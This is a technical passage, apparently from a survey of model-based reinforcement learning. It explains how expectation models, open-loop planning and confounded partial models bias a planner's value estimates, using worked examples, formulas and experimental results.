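When the value function is nonlinear, the value of the average outcome usually differs from the average value of the outcomes. Better training does not remove this difference, because the planner averages the outcomes before evaluating them. The difference remains even if the model predicts the mean exactly and the value function is correct for every state.

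*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates this with a number that is 0 or 2 with equal chance. Averaging first and then squaring gives 1, while squaring first and then averaging gives 2. Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proposed in 1906, gives the direction of the difference. If a function is convex, meaning that its graph curves upward like that of the square, the average of its values is never less than its value at the average. If it is concave, and so curves downward, the average of its values is never more. The difference has a name, the Jensen gap. For a value function $v$ and a random next state $X$, it is

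$$\mathbb{E}[v(X)] - v(\mathbb{E}[X])$$

With a positive gap the planner undervalues the action, and with a negative gap it overvalues it.

### Passing a pillar and throwing a ball

A robot drives towards a pillar on a slippery floor. If it goes straight on, it slides 1 metre to the left or 1 metre to the right with equal chance. Both sides are clear, and getting past is worth 10. An expectation model predicts the average position, which is in the middle of the pillar, where the value is −10. The robot could also take a detour that is worth 6 for certain. A planner using this model compares −10 with 6 and takes the detour, although driving on is worth 10 whichever way the robot slides.

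Suppose the agent throws a ball at a target that has a ditch 2 metres to each side. The ball is worth 10 on the target, 5 if it lands 1 metre to the left, and −10 in a ditch. A careful throw always lands 1 metre to the left. A wild throw lands in either ditch with equal probability, so its average landing point is the target. A planner that uses an expectation model values the wild throw at 10, the value of that average point, so it chooses the wild throw and gets −10 every time.

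The planner's estimate is off by 20 in both cases, but the robot loses 4 and the thrower loses 15, because the loss also depends on the value of the alternative. The robot never drives on, so it never sees evidence against its choice. The thrower sees the evidence at every throw, but if it chooses actions by looking one step ahead with its model, the evidence doesn't change its choice, because it already knows the value of a ditch, the value of the target and the true average landing point. A Dyna-Q agent, which also learns action values from real experience, would do somewhat better. Its real updates would pull the value of the wild throw towards −10, while simulated updates from an expectation model would keep pulling it back towards 10.

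### The size and sign of the error

A Taylor expansion gives an estimate of the gap. Let $\mathbf{m}$ be the mean of the next feature vector $X$, and let $\Sigma$ be its covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature on the diagonal and, elsewhere, how strongly each pair of features varies together. Close to $\mathbf{m}$,

$$v(X) \approx v(\mathbf{m}) + \nabla v(\mathbf{m})^\top (X - \mathbf{m}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(X - \mathbf{m})^\top \mathbf{H}\,(X - \mathbf{m})$$

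where $\nabla v(\mathbf{m})$ is the slope of the value function at the mean and $\mathbf{H}$ is the matrix of its second derivatives there, which measures its curvature. On average the slope term is zero, because $X - \mathbf{m}$ averages to zero. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[v(X)] - v(\mathbf{m}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf{H}\Sigma)$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the right-hand side is half the curvature times the variance.

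The curve $20y^2 - 10$ fits the robot's three values, −10 at the pillar and 10 on either side. Its curvature is 40 and the variance of the position is 1, so the gap is half their product, +20. For the ball, the curve $10 - 5x^2$ gives 10 on the target, 5 at 1 metre and −10 in the ditches. Its curvature is −10 and the variance is 4, so the gap is −20. Both results are exact because the curves are quadratic. In general, an expectation model makes a planner too pessimistic about outcomes scattered around a hazard and too optimistic about outcomes scattered around a goal.

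With several features, the gap depends on their covariances as well as their variances. The nonlinear value function for the two trays, 10 times the product of the features, has no curvature along either feature alone, so the gap is 10 times their covariance. The covariance is −0.25 for the single ball, 0.25 for two balls that move together and 0 for two independent balls, which gives gaps of −2.5, +2.5 and 0. Adding each gap to the planner's estimate of 2.5 gives the true value for that board.

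The gap between the value of the average outcome and the average value of the outcomes is negligible when the value function is nearly straight over the range of outcomes, or when the outcomes lie close together. It can also vanish when the function's upward curvature in one direction cancels its downward curvature in another. Even a large gap doesn't change which action is best if it is the same for every action, as in linear systems with quadratic costs and outcome covariance that doesn't depend on the action. For other costs, or when the covariance does depend on the action, *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026), a paper on models that predict learned representations, recommends sampling outcomes.

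If the curvature is bounded over the whole range of outcomes, the gap between the average value and the value of the average outcome lies between half the lowest curvature times the variance and half the highest curvature times the variance. Mishra (2026), in *Refinements of Jensen's Inequality for Twice-Differentiable Convex Functions with Bounded Hessian*, proves this for one feature, and *Finite-sample risk bounds for maximum likelihood estimation with arbitrary penalties* (2017) proves the equivalent for vectors. Mishra also proves that the error of the second-order estimate is at most one sixth of the largest third derivative times the average cubed distance from the mean. If the noise is Gaussian, the third-order term and all later odd terms average to zero, as *Value Function Estimators for Feynman-Kac Forward-Backward SDEs in Stochastic Optimal Control* (2021) notes, so the error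 is fourth order.

A planner can therefore correct most of a small error if its model predicts the covariance along with the mean. *Kernel Taylor-Based Value Function Approximation for Continuous-State Markov Decision Processes* (Xu, Yin and Liu, 2020) builds this correction into a planner for robots on rough terrain. It expands the value function around the current state, which turns the Bellman equation into one that needs only the mean and covariance of the robot's movement. The paper uses these two quantities because engineers can usually estimate them from old data or offline tests, while an accurate model of every possible movement is unrealistic.

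### States that never occur and disasters that vanish

So far the value function has been right about every state, including the average one. But a neural network value function is trained on states the agent has visited, and the average of several outcomes may not be among them. Suppose the robot has always slid clear of the pillar, so the network has been trained only on positions −1 and 1, both worth 10. The functions $10$, $20y^2 - 10$ and $1010 - 1000y^2$ all fit these data exactly, but at position 0 they give 10, −10 and 1,010. The network's output there depends on its architecture and starting weights. The second-order correction doesn't help, since it relies on the curvature at the same unvisited point. Because a planner looks for the action with the highest value, it will tend to choose actions whose value the network greatly overestimates.

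The thrower has a different problem. Its average outcome, a ball on the target, is an ordinary state whose value the network may estimate accurately, but the wild throw never produces that state.

Even when the average state is close to a likely one, its value can also leave out a rare disaster. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut along a cliff by following the centre line of a path 2 metres wide. It stays on the line 99% of the time, and the trip is worth 10. The other 1% of the time it slides 10 metres, over the edge, which is worth −1,000. The average position is 0.1 metres from the line, which is still on the path, so the planner gives the shortcut a value of 10. The correct value is $0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 1000 = -0.1$, so a longer road worth 9 is better.

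The value function is flat at 0.1 metres, so its curvature there is zero. The second-order estimate of the gap is therefore zero, but the true gap is −10.1. Bounds based on smooth curvature don't apply to a sudden drop. *Bounds on the Jensen Gap, and Implications for Mean-Concentrated Distributions* (2017) gives a bound that covers functions like this one, but for the cliff, the version that uses only the variance shows just that the gap is below about 1,230. Skewed outcomes cause milder errors even for smooth functions. In Mishra's insurance example, losses have a long tail and the cost of a loss grows exponentially, so an insurer that corrects only for the variance still charges too little.

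### Planning on the mean and planning on the full mixture

How much averaging the outcomes matters in practice depends on the task. A planning experiment can measure this by giving the same model to two planners, one that averages the predicted outcomes and one that doesn't. *MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) runs such an experiment with a mixture density network, a neural network that outputs several Gaussians, each with its own mean, covariance and probability. The network is trained to make the observed outcomes as probable as possible. It can represent two separate futures, but a planner can still average them into one.

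Huang first tests prediction alone. A point in the plane jumps to one of two places, a distance $2\delta$ apart, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.12 blurs the landing point. Huang scores predictions by energy distance, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. At $\delta = 1.25$, averaged over five training runs, a deterministic network scored 0.87, a network with one Gaussian 0.19, and the mixture 0.002. The single Gaussian had as many parameters as the mixture, so size does not explain the difference. At $\delta = 0.1$ and below, the single Gaussian did as well as the mixture or slightly better, because the two places are then less than two standard deviations apart and the distribution has only one peak.

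In the planning experiment, a robot starts to the left of a round obstacle with radius 0.18, and its goal is to the right of the obstacle. The robot chooses one number $u$ between −0.55 and 0.55, which bends its whole twelve-step path up or down. A hidden random event then pushes the path another 0.24 up or down at its middle, with probabilities that depend on $u$, and each step adds a little noise. The cost is the path length, plus 8 for a collision.

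The mixture had two components, the same number as the simulator's branches, and Huang trained it on 8,000 paths. Each planner compared 41 values of $u$. For each value, the mean planner computed the average path and its cost, while the full planner drew 128 paths and averaged their costs. Huang then ran each chosen action 768 times in the simulator. The results, again averaged over five runs, include planners with other models and an oracle that chose actions by sampling from the simulator.

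| Planner | Collisions | Path length | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, mean path only | 55.6% | 1.20 | 5.65 |
| Mixture, sampled paths | 0.25% | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| Deterministic network | 55.9% | 1.20 | 5.67 |
| Single Gaussian, sampled paths | 0.0% | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Several fixed paths with probabilities | 6.0% | 1.16 | 1.64 |
| Oracle | 0.18% | 1.16 | 1.18 |

The 56% follows from the simulator's equations. Consider a robot that starts level with the centre of the obstacle. With no bend, it is equally likely to pass 0.24 above the centre or 0.24 below it, and both paths clear the obstacle. The average path runs straight through the middle, so the mean planner gives it the full penalty. With a bend of 0.22, the average path passes 0.183 above the centre and just clears the obstacle. The real paths pass 0.46 above the centre and 0.02 below it, and about 58% of the time the robot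 takes the lower one and hits the obstacle. The mean planner therefore makes the errors of both the pillar and the ball in one decision, because it predicts a crash for the best action and treats an action that usually ends in a crash as safe.

Huang repeated the comparison with collision penalties of 2, 4 and 16. The mean planner still collided about 56% of the time, because the average path it chose had no collision to penalize.

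The other models show which parts of the distribution matter. The single Gaussian has the right mean and roughly the right spread, but it puts much of its probability between the two branches, where the robot never goes. Its planner avoided every collision by taking paths 25% longer than necessary. Their length of 1.45 is consistent with a bend of a little over 0.5, at which both real paths pass on the same side of the obstacle. The model with several fixed paths found both branches but left out the noise around them, so its planner passed too close to the obstacle and collided 6% of the time. When Huang's planner used the mixture more cautiously, minimizing the average cost of the worst 10% of outcomes, collisions fell to 0.16% and the paths became only slightly longer.

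These numbers come from a task that Huang designed with a branching future and a cost that changes abruptly, so they show how badly planning on the mean can do, not how badly it usually does. The model also predicted the robot's position directly, without having to learn a representation from images. The comparison between the first two rows is still convincing because both planners used the same trained model and differed only in when they took the average. Sampling takes more computation, with 5,248 paths to evaluate for each decision instead of 41.

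### Computing the average value exactly

Sampling has its own drawback, which is noise in the estimated values. Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, avoid both the noise and the error of the mean by choosing a model and a value function whose combination they can average with a formula. The model predicts a Gaussian next state with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The value function is a sum of $M$ bell-shaped bumps, known as radial basis functions, with fixed centres $c_i$, fixed widths that the matrices $\Lambda_i$ determine, and learned weights $w_i$:

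$$V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(s - c_i)^\top \Lambda_i (s - c_i)\right)$$

The product of two Gaussian curves is another Gaussian curve, whose area has a simple formula. The expected value is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[V(s')] = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, |\mathbf{I} + \Sigma\Lambda_i|^{-1/2} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - c_i)^\top \Lambda_i(\mathbf{I} + \Sigma\Lambda_i)^{-1}(\mu - c_i)\right)$$

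With one feature, a bump of width $\ell$ and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula multiplies the bump's height by $\ell/\sqrt{\ell^2 + \sigma^2}$ and widens it to $\sqrt{\ell^2 + \sigma^2}$. Suppose the target is a bump of height 10 and width 1 metre, and throws are centred on it with a standard deviation of 2 metres. A planner that uses only the mean gives a throw a value of 10, while the formula gives 4.5. The second-order estimate gives −10, which is impossible because the bump is never negative. If throws are off by 3 metres on average, the same noise raises their value from 0.1 to 1.8, because some now land near the target.

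Only the weights change during training, so this value function is linear in the bumps. The formula in effect averages each bump over the possible next states, so it is an expectation model for the bumps. Sharma and Precup derive this model from a distribution model instead of learning it. It meets the linearity condition from Wan and colleagues' proof, and it keeps the low variance that Kudashkina and colleagues list among the advantages of expectation models.

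The remaining obstacle is that the Bellman equation for the best policy needs the highest action value in each possible next state. Sharma and Precup make the action value a quadratic function of the action, with maximum $V(s)$ in each state, so the planner only has to average $V$ over the possible next states. To account for the agent's uncertainty about the environment as well as the environment's randomness, they train several models and combine them into one Gaussian, whose covariance includes the disagreement between the models' means.

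Sharma and Precup test the method, MoCA, on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. The physics is deterministic, but Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 or 0.05 corrupts the agent's observations. One baseline is MoCA with the covariance set to zero, which plans on the mean. On the cart, this baseline did about as well as a similar method with no model. Full MoCA did better than both, and better than soft actor-critic, a standard model-free algorithm. The gap widened as the noise increased. On the pendulum, they also replaced the formula with an average over 4 or 16 sampled next states. The agent did better with 16 samples than with 4, but it still learned more slowly and reached lower returns than with the formula. These results come from ten training runs per method.

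The evidence that covariance matters in these tasks is good, but the tasks suit the method. Sharma and Precup chose Gaussian noise to match their model, and neither task has outcomes that split into separate branches. For the wild throw that always lands exactly 2 metres to one side or the other, the true average over the same bump is 1.35. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives 4.5, because it puts probability on the target, where the throw never lands. The formula could handle branches if the model output a mixture, since the average over a mixture is the weighted sum of the averages over its components. However, Sharma and Precup condense their mixture of models into a single Gaussian.

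The bumps also limit how large a problem the method can handle. It used 128 of them for the pendulum's three observed variables and 256 for the cart's five, and the number needed grows steeply with each added dimension. Sharma and Precup suggest applying the formula in a small learned latent space but have not yet tried it.

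## Why do averages hide the benefit of reacting to chance?

A linear value function removes the error that curvature causes, but a planner with an expectation model can still undervalue an action. An agent that sees how a gamble turned out can respond to the result, and much of the gamble's value may come from that response. An expectation model averages the outcomes into one situation, so the planner assumes the agent will respond the same way to all of them.

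### One response for all outcomes

Suppose that an action leads to a random next state $S'$, and that $q(S',a')$ is the value of taking action $a'$ there. An agent that sees $S'$ can get $\max_{a'} q(S',a')$. In every next state, this maximum is at least as large as the value of any particular action. The same is therefore true of the averages over next states, even for the action with the highest average:

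$$\mathbb{E}[\max_{a'} q(S',a')] \;\ge\; \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[q(S',a')]$$

The left side is the average value of the best response to each next state, and the right side is the value of the best response to the average. They are equal only if a single action is best in every next state that can occur. Otherwise, the difference is what the agent gains by seeing the outcome before it chooses. Ignoring this gain always makes a planner undervalue actions whose outcomes have different best responses, whereas a curved value function can make it too optimistic or too pessimistic.

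Making the action values linear doesn't help. Each action's value can be a straight line in the features, but the maximum of these lines has a kink wherever the best action changes.

Kudashkina and colleagues show this with a three-state problem. From state 1, action A leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. In state 2, A ends the episode with a reward of 0, and B ends it with a reward of −5. In state 3, the rewards are reversed. An agent that observes which state it has reached can always avoid the penalty, so taking A in state 1 is worth 0.

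With one-hot features, the average next vector is (0, 0.5, 0.5). At this vector, A has a value of $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times (-5) = -2.5$, and so does B. The planner therefore values the move at −2.5. If the agent could instead end the episode in state 1 for a reward of −1, the planner would choose that.

The error comes from the planner, which looks for the best action at the averaged vector instead of in each of the two states. The model is not the cause, because with one-hot features an expectation model is also a distribution model.

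In the experiment, Q-learning without a model settled at an average reward of about −0.25. The agent took a random action 10% of the time, and half of those actions were wrong, which lowered the average reward by $0.05 \times 5 = 0.25$ per episode. It had therefore learned the best policy. An agent that planned with a learned expectation model and action values did not learn this policy, even with 20 planning updates at each step.

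### Planning with state values

The general argument compares two update targets. For an action value that is linear in the features, with a weight vector $\mathbf{w}_{a'}$ for each action, the correct target is

$$r(\mathbf{s},a) + \gamma \sum_{\mathbf{s}'} p(\mathbf{s}'|\mathbf{s},a)\, \max_{a'} \mathbf{w}_{a'}^\top \mathbf{s}'$$

An expectation model supplies only the average of $\mathbf{s}'$, so the planner would have to average first and then maximize, which in general gives a smaller number. Kudashkina and colleagues point out that a 2010 planning method by Sorg and Singh did exactly this. For a state value, the target is

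$$\max_a\,[\,r(\mathbf{s},a) + \gamma\,\mathbf{w}^\top \bar{\mathbf{s}}(\mathbf{s},a)\,]$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{s}}$ is the average next feature vector. Now the maximum is outside the average, because it is over the actions available in the current state, which the agent can see. The benefit of reacting later is already in the weights. In the three-state problem, updating state 2 gives it a value of 0, since A is available there, and updating state 3 does the same. The average of the two is 0, the correct value of the move. Kudashkina and colleagues conclude that planning with an expectation model must update state values.

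This solution relies more on the features. Suppose the agent can land anywhere between −1 and 1, and its two actions are worth $-2.5 + 2.5x$ and $-2.5 - 2.5x$ at position $x$. Both are linear in $x$, but the state value is $-2.5 + 2.5|x|$, so a linear state-value function needs $|x|$ as an additional feature to represent it. The designer therefore has to anticipate where the best action changes when choosing features.

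State values also don't tell the agent what to do, since they don't distinguish between actions. Kudashkina and colleagues try three ways of choosing:

- The agent looks one step ahead. Before each real action, it uses the model to compute $b(\mathbf{s},a) = r(\mathbf{s},a) + \gamma\,\mathbf{w}^\top\bar{\mathbf{s}}(\mathbf{s},a)$ for every available action and takes the one with the highest result. This needs no extra parameters, but the agent has to call the model once per action while the environment waits.
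- The agent stores the results. During planning, it trains a separate action-value function to match $b(\mathbf{s},a)$, then acts on that function directly. The stored values are safe to use because the planner never maximizes them at an averaged vector.
- The agent trains a policy. Planning raises the probability of actions for which $b(\mathbf{s},a)$ exceeds the current state value and lowers it for the rest.

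The last two do the work ahead of time, so the agent can respond faster, but they have more parameters to learn.

The test problem is a corridor of nine cells with an exit at each end. One exit is the goal and gives a reward of 20, the other gives 0, and each step gives −1. The agent chooses to move left or right, but a third of the time it moves in the opposite direction. Each cell's features are a random vector of 14 zeros and ones. Over 20,000 episodes, Q-learning reached the same performance as an agent that planned with action values and the true model. An agent that planned with action values and a learned expectation model stayed below that level.

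The corridor is weaker evidence than the three-state problem. Under these rules, the best move is towards the goal from every cell except possibly the one beside the other exit. The agent therefore gains little from seeing where it has landed before choosing its next move, and averaging alone should reduce its performance only slightly. Some of the shortfall probably comes from errors in the learned model and values.

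A second experiment made moves more reliable, with one in ten going the wrong way, and swapped the two exits every 500 episodes. Q-learning's reward fell to about −7 after the first swap and to about 4 after a later one. Planning with action values recovered faster than Q-learning but earned less overall. Looking one step ahead with state values did well throughout and recovered fastest from every swap. Storing the results led to slower recovery than looking ahead, and training a policy was also more sensitive to the swaps, though it recovered faster than Q-learning. Kudashkina and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and results from one small corridor don't show which of the three methods is best in general.

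### Fixed plans and plans that react

Choosing the best action for the average outcome gives the value of a plan that commits to its next action before the agent sees the outcome. Planning researchers call a plan open-loop if it fixes all its actions in advance, and closed-loop if it chooses each action after observing what has happened so far.

Murphy gives an example with two steps and two actions, up and down. Going down first leads to a reward of 20 whatever the agent does next. Going up first leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one of them, going up again gives a reward of 30 and going down gives nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. The fixed plans up-up and up-down each average 15, so the best fixed plan is to go down first and get 20. An agent that reacts to the state it reaches can go up first and then get 30 every time.

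Many planners search for a fixed plan, carry out only its first action, and then plan again from wherever the agent ends up. This recovers some of the benefit of reacting, but not in Murphy's example, where the mistake is in the first action. By the time the agent plans again, it can no longer get the 30.

An optimal closed-loop plan can't do worse than an open-loop one. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (2026) notes that a planner that sees the intermediate states can ignore them and follow any fixed sequence of actions. But closed-loop planning takes more computation and memory. With two actions and two possible outcomes at each step, there are 1,024 fixed sequences of ten actions, but more than a million paths of actions and outcomes. *Memory Bounded Open-Loop Planning in Large POMDPs using Thompson Sampling* (2019) reports that open-loop planners are competitive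 when computation or memory is too limited for the problem, because they have a much smaller space to search. With more of both, closed-loop planning has the advantage. *Adaptive Thompson Sampling Stacks for Memory Bounded Open-Loop Planning* (2019) reports that open-loop planning generally converges to suboptimal solutions when outcomes are random.

### Learning from an agent that reacted

An open-loop planner with an accurate model is too pessimistic about chance, but a planner that learns its model from an agent's own experience can be far too optimistic. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, using a problem called FuzzyBear. An agent goes into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. It can hug the bear or run away. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy bear, −0.5 for hugging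 the grizzly bear, and 0 for running away.

An agent that looks at the bear before deciding hugs the teddy bear and runs from the grizzly bear, which earns $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$ on average. An agent that commits in advance averages $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-0.5) = 0.25$ if it hugs and 0 if it runs, so the best fixed plan earns half as much as reacting to the bear.

Now suppose the agent learns a model that predicts the reward from the starting state and a sequence of actions, without any information about the bear. Rezende and colleagues call this a partial model because it neither receives nor predicts everything the agent observes. Partial models are popular because predicting whole images is slow and difficult. MuZero's model also rolls forward from the starting state using only the actions.

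If the training data come from an agent that has learned to hug only teddy bears, every visit that included a hug paid 1, so the model predicts 1 for "visit the forest, then hug". Bayes' rule gives the prediction for any behaviour. Write $b$ for the bear, $a$ for the response, $r(b,a)$ for the reward that follows, and $\pi(a|b)$ for the probability that the policy behind the data responds to bear $b$ with $a$. The model then predicts

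$$\hat r(a) = \sum_b \frac{\Pr(b)\,\pi(a|b)}{\sum_{b'} \Pr(b')\,\pi(a|b')}\; r(b,a)$$

The fraction is the probability of each bear given that the agent chose this response. If the agent hugs 90% of teddy bears and 10% of grizzly bears, then 90% of its hugs go to teddy bears, and the model predicts $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-0.5) = 0.85$. If the agent ignores the bear and acts at random, the fraction is 0.5 for each, and the model predicts 0.25, which is the correct value of the fixed plan.

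The bear is what statisticians call a confounder, an unobserved cause of both the action and the result. The hug did not produce the good outcome so much as the good prospect produced the hug. Rezende and colleagues give a medical parallel, in which a model learns that leaving hospital makes people more likely to be healthy. The planner needs the expected reward when something other than the bear determines the action, which the notation $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ expresses:

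$$\mathbb{E}[r\,|\,\mathrm{do}(a)] = \sum_b \Pr(b)\,r(b,a)$$

This formula does not contain $\pi$, so it stays valid when the policy changes. It gives 0.25 for visiting and hugging.

The consequences depend on the reward for staying at home. Rezende and colleagues set it to 0.6, which makes staying at home the best choice. The table also includes a reward of 0.4, in which case the agent should go into the forest.

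| How the planner values the forest | Value | Home pays 0.6 | Home pays 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan that reacts to the bear | 0.5 | stays home, correctly | visits, correctly |
| Best fixed plan | 0.25 | stays home, correctly | stays home, wrongly |
| Model trained on an agent that hugs only teddy bears | 1 | visits, wrongly | visits, correctly but by luck |

The confounded model's overestimate grows as the agent gets better at telling the bears apart, so better data do not fix the model and in one sense make it worse. Exploration reduces the overestimate only slowly. If the agent follows the best policy but takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$, it hugs a fraction $1 - \varepsilon/2$ of the teddy bears and $\varepsilon/2$ of the grizzly bears, so the model predicts a reward of $1 - 0.75\varepsilon$ for hugging. This prediction falls below 0.6, the reward for going home,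 only if the agent acts at random more than 53% of the time.

A sample model with the same inputs would not help either. It would always draw a reward of 1 for a hug, because every hug in the data was followed by that reward. The planner needs a model that draws the bear first, so that the planner can respond to it.

### The same bias in learned action sequences

Methods that never build an explicit model can have the same problem. Some recent algorithms learn the value of whole sequences of actions, often called chunks, because this spreads information about distant rewards faster. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) shows that such a value function can't distinguish a sequence that succeeded by luck from one that succeeded because the agent was reacting as it went along. The paper attributes this to the intermediate states, which influenced the actions in the data but are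 not inputs to the value function.

Their measure of the problem compares the distribution of states that follow an action sequence in the data with the distribution that would result if the agent replayed the sequence without looking at the states along the way. The data are strongly open-loop consistent, with error $\varepsilon_h$, if, for every action sequence in the data, the probability of any event differs by at most $\varepsilon_h$ between the two distributions. For example, if the agent hugs only teddy bears, it always meets a teddy bear when the data contain the sequence "visit, hug", but it would meet one only half the time in a replay, so the error is 0.5.

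If the error is small, the learned sequences are provably close to optimal, but the error must be very small for this guarantee to be useful. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and sequences of five actions, the bound on the loss exceeds the largest possible return, 100, once $\varepsilon_h$ passes about 0.034. If the two distributions match only on average over the sequences, the loss can be almost half of the largest possible return, because a rare sequence that happened to succeed can look certain to succeed.

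An agent can regain the ability to react by learning values for long action sequences but having its policy output only the first few actions before it looks again. Li and colleagues tested this on a simulated task in which a robot arm moves three cubes. With 25-step values, a policy that output 5 actions at a time succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 21% for one that committed to all 25. A policy that acted one step at a time succeeded 76% of the time. In a large maze with a simulated humanoid, however, the one-step policy succeeded 92% of the time and the five-step policy 51%. These results don't show how much of the gain comes from reacting to chance, since short sequences are also easier for a network to learn.

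### Conditioning on the agent's intention

The most obvious way to remove confounding is to give the model everything the agent observed. A model that samples a full observation at each step and uses it as the next input is correct for any policy, but it is slow when the observations are images, and a search tree would need a branch for every possible image. Another way is to collect data with a policy that ignores its observations, but such a policy rarely reaches the interesting parts of a complex environment.

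Rezende and colleagues look for something smaller. In a reinforcement-learning agent, the observation influences the action only through the agent's own computations, and the designer can record any of them. They choose a variable $z$ that sits between the agent's state and its action, such that the action depends on the state only through $z$. The agent first computes $z$ and then picks an action given $z$. Causal inference calls such a variable a backdoor, and it allows the model to recover the effect of an action $x$ on an outcome $y$ from ordinary data:

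$$p(y|\mathrm{do}(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{p(z)}[\,p(y|z,x)\,]$$

The model learns to predict $z$ from its latent state, then updates that state with both $z$ and the action. During planning, it samples or lists values of $z$, and the planner chooses an action for each one. The planner must not choose $z$ itself, because $z$ represents chance events that the agent can't control.

The simplest choice for $z$ is the intended action, the action the agent would take if it did not explore. In FuzzyBear, an agent with the best policy intends to hug half the time and to run half the time. When it intends to hug, the bear is a teddy bear, so hugging is worth 1. When it intends to run, the bear is a grizzly bear, so hugging is worth −0.5 and running 0. The planner computes

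$$\sum_z \Pr(z)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[r\,|\,z,a] = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$$

The planner again takes the maximum inside the average, so it computes the value of a plan that reacts, although the model never predicts a bear. The intention carries as much information about the bear as the policy used. For the agent that hugs 90% of teddy bears and 10% of grizzly bears, the planner computes 0.425, which is what that agent earns. If the agent's intentions are random, they carry no information about the bear, and the planner computes 0.25. If the agent intends to hug only grizzly bears, the planner does the opposite of the intention and computes 0.5.

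Alternatives to the intended action contain more information but have greater drawbacks. The policy's vector of action probabilities reveals more about the state when those probabilities differ between states. The agent's whole internal state is the most informative, but it is hard to predict and full of irrelevant detail that makes the simulations noisier.

Every version needs exploration. If the agent always does what it intends, the data contain no cases where it intended to run but hugged, so the model's prediction of what would follow is a guess. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) argues more generally that a predictor trained on observed behaviour can be used as a model of interventions only if the data cover the actions in question and there is a valid argument that they identify the causal effect. The remedy of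 Rezende and colleagues provides such an argument, but the agent must still explore for the data to cover those actions.

The planner is also limited to policies that respond to $z$. If it finds a better one, the agent must follow that policy, collect new data and retrain the model before improving further.

### How well the remedy works

Rezende and colleagues first compared the two kinds of model by calculating what each would learn from 500 random policies if there were no training error. On FuzzyBear, the corrected model, which includes the intended action, always gave a value at least as high as that of the policy that produced the data, and the agent could achieve that value in the real environment. The confounded model overestimated the value more as the policies improved. In the version with a home that gives a reward of 0.6, an agent planning with the corrected model stayed home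 whichever policy produced the data.

They then trained models on data from an agent that went into the forest half the time and chose the best response to the bear 90% of the time. A second policy, trained only on simulated experience from the confounded model, earned less than 0.6 but was predicted to earn more. With the corrected model, it earned 0.6, as predicted. Similarly, a tree search with learned models repeatedly chose the forest when it used the confounded model and stayed home when it used the corrected one.

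Two larger tests gave less clear-cut results. In MiniPacman, a small version of the arcade game with randomly moving ghosts, all the models learned from the same pretrained policy. Planning with the confounded model scored visibly lower, and tree search with the corrected model found a much better policy than the pretrained one. MuZero's search is less vulnerable than this result might suggest, partly because the confounding does not affect its value for the first action.

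In the other test, an agent explored a three-dimensional maze in which food appeared at random on the left or the right. Here $z$ was the vector of policy probabilities. While the policy still varied its actions, the corrected model generated food in about half of its simulated runs, as it should, and the confounded model generated food too often. As the policy became more deterministic later in training, the corrected model also became too optimistic. Rezende and colleagues say some permanent random exploration would prevent this.

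The correction covers only changes in the agent's policy. If the number of grizzly bears in the forest increased, the model would be wrong until it learned from new data. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists robustness to other changes in the environment among the questions this work leaves open.

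## What happens when a prediction is fed back into the model?

A planner that looks several steps ahead builds a rollout by feeding each prediction back into the model. With an expectation model, the rollout can be wrong even if every prediction is the correct average for its input. Suppose the state is a single number. The action "jump" changes it to −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the action "square" replaces it with its square. After a jump and a square, the state is always 1. An expectation model correctly predicts an average of 0 after the jump, but then squares 0, so its rollout ends at 0.

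A linear value function does not prevent this. If the value of a state is simply its number, the planner correctly values the jump at 0, but it also gives 0 to the two actions together, which are worth 1. The proof by Wan and colleagues covers a single prediction. The second call applies the model to an average, and squaring is not linear. The average stays correct over a longer rollout if the average next feature vector is itself a linear function of the current one, so that each action multiplies the vector by a matrix:

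$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}_{t+k}] = \mathbf{F}_{a_k} \cdots \mathbf{F}_{a_2}\mathbf{F}_{a_1}\,\mathbf{x}_t$$

In the example, a designer could add the square of the number as a second feature. The average after the jump is then (0, 1), and the squaring step just copies the second entry into the first. An option model avoids the problem within one option, because one call predicts the average at the end of the whole behavior.

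If "square" is learned, its training data contain only the inputs −1 and +1, so they don't determine its output at 0, just as the robot's experience didn't determine the value of the pillar. The average also moves further from the data as more chance events enter the rollout. If each step sets one more yes-or-no feature by a fair coin flip, then after $n$ steps the average vector has $n$ entries of 0.5, and its distance from every possible outcome is $\sqrt{n}/2$, which is 1 after four flips and 5 after a hundred.

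### Missed endings and blurry video

Averages are a poor guide to events that either happen or don't, such as the end of an episode. Suppose the robot on the cliff path, with the edge 1 metre to its right, now has a 1% chance at every step of sliding 10 metres to the right, over the edge, which ends the episode. Its average predicted position moves 0.1 metres to the right at every step. If the planner ends the rollout when the predicted position is past the edge, the rollout always ends on the eleventh step. The real robot can fall on the first step, but it has about a 90% chance of still being on the path after eleven.

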